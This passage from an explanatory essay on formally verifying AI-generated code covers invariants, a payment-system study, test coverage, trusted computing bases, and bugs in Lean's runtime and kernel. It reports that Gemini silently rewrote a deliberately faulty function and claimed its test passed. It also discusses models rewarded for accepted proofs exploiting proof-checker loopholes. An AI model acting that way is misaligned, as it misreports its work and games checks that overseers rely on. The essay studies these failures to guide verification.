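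The invariants can also be wrong. A textbook invariant for Raft is that committed entries are in durable storage. For speed, MongoDB can be configured to report a write as committed while a majority of servers still hold it only in memory. Specula found this choice in the project's revision history and used a weaker invariant, which was sensible because the engineers had made the choice deliberately. But an agent that adjusts invariants to fit the code could also mistake a bug for a design decision, so Specula requires evidence of intent from comments, documents or past changes.

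Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 200 of them through model checking. They reported 89 to developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One of the bugs was a deadlock that had been in the GNU compiler's library for parallel programs since 2021. Half of the failures that model checking found took at least nine steps to occur, so ordinary tests could easily miss them. Invariants are good at finding bugs in concurrent systems, at least when trace validation has first checked the system model against the code. The bug count doesn't show how many wrong behaviours satisfied every invariant.

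### A restaurant's payment system

Language models wrote few of these systems. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examines one exception, the payment software that Claude models wrote for Dubray's restaurant. The software has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company Finix in agreement. The register can't communicate with the terminal directly, so it has to poll Finix every two seconds for updates.

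In the first of the study's two parts, seven language models from Anthropic and Mistral read the code and wrote 105 specifications in three formats. Dubray graded the specifications on 101 transitions recorded while the real code ran against an emulator of Finix. In the simplest format, the models' average scores ranged from 88% to 100%.

A specification could omit an important rule and still score high. Under one rule, an order is not paid if the bank approves less than the full amount. Deleting that rule from a correct specification made only three of the 101 transitions fail. Mistral's largest model left it out in all five attempts at the simplest format and still scored 97%.

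In the second part, TLC checked a separate system model, which Claude agents had built with references to lines of the code. The graded specifications were not used here, so their scores don't measure how well they would find bugs. One invariant requires, roughly, that if Finix has charged the customer, the register must not end up showing "cancelled" or "declined" unless there is a record of the payment or a note that lets the software recover it later.

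The invariants held in every reachable state when the only problems were the lost messages, retries and late cancellations that the code already handled. Dubray then added five more complications one at a time, and each broke an invariant. In the worst case, an employee cancels while the request to create the charge is still on its way to Finix. There is nothing to cancel yet, so the register shows "cancelled". The request then arrives, the customer taps a card, and Finix takes the money, but the register never records the payment.

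The study found seven gaps. TLC found four, building the system model exposed another, and running the code in the test set-up exposed two. Dubray reproduced three of the seven with the real code and the emulator. In one run, the register marked a $21.80 order as paid after receiving $16.80. When TLC checked a repaired design with all five complications at once, it found a mistake in the repair, which a second patch fixed.

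These are serious faults in software that handles real payments, and checking the invariants was a good way to find them. But the study covers one payment system, whose owner also audited it and invented its programming pattern. Claude models wrote the code, the system model and the repair. Nobody has repeated the work independently. TLC checked only that a recovery remains possible, not that it always eventually happens.

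The emulator was also a weak point, because it came from the same project as the code. When the register sends a duplicate request, Finix's reply identifies the original payment in a different place from the one the code reads. The emulator put the identification where the code reads it, so every test of this recovery procedure passed, although the procedure could never run against the real service. Dubray found the mistake by sending one duplicate request to Finix's own test server.

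## What the check leaves outside

Even if the bank has a complete specification and a list of invariants that entails it, generated code can pass the check and still be wrong. The check may not have covered the execution that goes wrong (premise 3), or the program may depend on something outside the check, such as a compiler or a network, that doesn't behave as expected (premise 4).

### Which executions each check covers

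| Check | Executions it covers |
|---|---|
| Proof | All of them, if the proof's assumptions are true |
| Bounded model checking | All of them up to a limit, such as ten requests |
| Random testing | Those that the test generator happens to produce |
| Run-time assertions | Those that occur in use, as they occur |

For example, the bank's program has to recognise repeated requests, so it keeps a list of request numbers. Suppose the generated code keeps only the latest 1,000. If request 17 arrives again after 1,000 others, the program moves the money twice. A model checker that tries every sequence of up to ten requests can't reach this fault. Random tests of 100 requests each can't reach it either, no matter how many the engineers run. An attempt at a proof would fail because it has to cover the case where the list is full. A run-time assertion would catch the fault the first time it affected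 a customer, if the test harness kept its own complete record of requests.

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) describes a real fault of this kind. Java's standard binary search found the middle of a range by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. In an array of more than about a billion elements, the sum can exceed the largest integer the program can store and come out negative. Nobody noticed for nearly a decade, because no test used an array that large. A proof would find this fault only if it modelled the machine's limited integers rather than the unlimited integers of ordinary arithmetic.

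### How often random tests miss a fault

If a fault shows on a fraction p of inputs, one random test misses it with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Fault shows on | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
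| 1 input in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Kiro's traffic-light test, with its 100 random sequences, would therefore miss a one-in-a-thousand fault about nine times out of ten. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3/p tests, where p is the chance that a single test triggers the fault, so a one-in-a-million fault takes three million. Computers can often run that many. But 1,000 tests would miss a one-in-10,000 fault about 90% of the time, and that fault would cause about 100 wrong transfers a day at a bank that handles a million.

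The formula is only as accurate as the value of p, which depends on how the generator chooses its inputs. Hughes found this when he changed the range of keys for his search tree. If the generator never produces the sequence that triggers a fault, p is 0 and no number of tests will find the fault. Customers may also send different inputs from the generator's, and an attacker will look for rare inputs.

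Proofs avoid this problem but are harder to get. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for 189 small Lean tasks. When a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove it incorrect. Claude proved 29 programs correct and left 113 undecided, while GPT-5.1 proved 35 correct and left 101 undecided. Neither model proved any program incorrect. Many of the undecided programs may well be correct, but a team that insisted on a proof would have had to reject them. Newer models would probably leave fewer undecided.

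### Assertions in the running program

A run-time assertion covers executions that no tester thought of, but it acts only after the code has gone wrong. Suppose the program credits the second account with 20 but doesn't debit the first. The assertion fails because the total is 120 instead of 100. If the program hasn't yet saved the new balances, it can discard them, which keeps the bank's records right but leaves the customer without a transfer. If it has already notified another bank of the payment, discarding the balances doesn't recall the message. The code will repeat the error at the next request unless somebody repairs it.

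The violation may also come long after the fault. The program with the short list goes wrong when it deletes number 17, but the balances stay correct until the repeated request arrives, perhaps days later. An engineer who looks only at the step that broke the invariant will see an ordinary transfer.

### What a proof takes for granted

In the notation of the four premises, a proof shows that R ⊆ K *if* certain other things work as assumed. Computer scientists call these things, together with the specification, the *trusted computing base*. For a verified bank program they include

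- the proof tool, which might accept a wrong proof;
- the compiler, which translates the verified source into instructions for the machine;
- the libraries, including the code that allocates memory;
- the unverified code that reads requests from the network and writes balances to disk;
- the hardware and the environment, such as memory chips that keep what the program stored.

Even memory can fail to keep the values written to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that the values in neighbouring cells change. Engineers can add a description of the compiler or the chip to the theorem, but this makes the theorem much longer, and somebody then has to check the description.

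Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, measured how often such assumptions fail. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

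| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing required the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Code between the verified part and the outside world | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

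Nine of the 11 bugs in the last row made servers crash or hang. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicated message could overwrite newer data with old. Verdi's proof didn't cover memory use, and code that came directly from verified source ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

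The most alarming bug was in the build tool. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, which reported no errors, and so missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. It would then have accepted any program.

One of the specification bugs is the same as the bank's problem with request 17. IronFleet detected repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew of the omission but didn't consider it a bug, because they thought the property they had set out to prove didn't include detecting repeated requests. In the other case, an assertion in a Chapar test program could never fail because it checked a condition that the line above had already guaranteed.

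The zero for protocol bugs in the table is impressive because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for them in a study that took more than eight months. A sample of one year's bug reports from four mature, unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers caution against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. In IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, they found no bugs in the code around the verified part.

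They also built tests for the trusted parts, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests duplicate network messages or interrupt writes to disk. Others give the verifier a program it should reject, which takes very little work and would have exposed the faulty build tool.

An earlier study by Yang and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. As Fonseca and colleagues recount, this revealed more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. None of these 11 bugs was in the verified stages that optimise code, and several were in an unverified early stage. One of those made the compiled code evaluate −1 <= 1 as false. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of that stage.

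### A bug in a program proved correct

A case from 2026 involves generated code. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean and proved theorems about it. Lean's slides of June 2026 present it as a program that an AI had "proved" correct. Its main theorem is, in simplified notation,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for all data under one gigabyte. (The slides give a later version, with a limit that the caller chooses.) On its own this theorem is too weak for a compression library, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Other theorems about lean-zip, and zlib's test suite, have to rule that out.

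The first-hand account of the bug is *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of lean-zip so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then told the agent to look for vulnerabilities. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found two bugs.

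One bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that allocates memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the program then reads data into a space that is too small for it. The theorem is about lean-zip's functions as Lean's logic defines them. Like every such proof, it assumes that the runtime works correctly, so this bug made premise 4 false.

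The other bug was in lean-zip itself, in the part that opens archive files. A small file could list an enormous data size, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part. The main theorem wouldn't have covered the file anyway, because it concerns only data that lean-zip has compressed. For a user who wants the program to handle a malicious archive without crashing, premise 1 was false.

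Neither bug contradicts the theorem, and the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code. That is a good result, but it is largely due to Lean's design, which prevents most memory errors even without a proof. The agent also searched mainly for crashes and memory errors, so its search was a weak test of whether the program compresses data correctly.

A later bug affected the translation from verified source to running code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that one of Lean's functions for cutting up text had a logical definition that didn't match its compiled code. Given a position far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole text. A program could therefore have a valid proof based on the logical definition but behave differently when run. Lean also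 lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so Trail of Bits could combine the two answers into a contradiction and "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions did show that it relied on compiled code. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

Sometimes the translation goes wrong because a model has changed the program. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a January 2026 post by formal-methods researchers, describes how they gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked for a property-based test. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, tested its own version and reported that it passed.

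### Whether the proof checker can be trusted

The same researchers warn that proof assistants were designed for cooperative users. Many of these tools let a user add assumptions or run code during the check. People who want a valid proof use these features carefully, but a model rewarded for every accepted proof may exploit them. The researchers could not yet name a case where an obscure flaw in a proof assistant had misled anyone this way, but they expected the risk to grow.

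Lean's manual advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and, where the stakes are high, to check them with a separate tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks each step, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. Comparator can't check proofs that rely on compiled code, so it would not accept the trick with Fermat's theorem. The user still has to trust the kernel, the isolation and comparator itself, and must have written the right theorem.

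The kernel had bugs too. In July 2026 the developers fixed two that would have let a malicious program obtain a proof of a false statement. Only the second affected people who used comparator, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July (on the first bug) and 28 July (on the second).

Comparator's page also offers an option to check each proof with nanoda, an independent kernel that a different programmer wrote in another language. Nanoda did not share the second bug. But someone had already published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. Skybrian's post on the forum Tildes, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation that the false proof used two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, and that nanoda's programmers had fixed theirs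 a week before Lean's was reported. Independent checking therefore still helps if users keep both kernels up to date, but it helps less when one kernel is a translation of another. A third kernel, lean4lean, had copied the faulty part of Lean's and shared its bug.

### Comparing the gaps

Running more tests can narrow the gap in premise 3, but it doesn't help when the list of invariants is too weak, because the idle bank program would pass every test.

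Faults in the trusted base also differ from omissions in the specification because many users share the trusted base. When Lean's developers repair the runtime, every Lean program gets the fix once its owner updates. If the bank's contract omits the rule about repeated requests, only the bank can discover the omission.

For a team that asks a model for ordinary business software, the gap between the invariants and what the team wants is probably a larger risk than the trusted base. In the experiments on generated code, weak contracts were common, while the July bugs in Lean's kernel took a specially constructed proof to exploit. Only two of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues counted were in specifications, but experts had written those specifications, for protocols that researchers had studied for years. A crash is also easier to recognise than a requirement that nobody wrote down. The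 next largest risk is probably the code that connects the program to networks and disks, which needs its own tests even when everything else has a proof.

Bugs in the proof checker matter more when someone is trying to get wrong code accepted, or when training can reward a model for wrong code that passes. A checker that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept any program, whereas a weak postcondition lets through only the wrong results it allows.

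Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of verified code to redundancy. A verified component goes wrong only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching one. This protection is weaker when one model writes both the code and the specification, because a single misunderstanding of the request can cause both mistakes.
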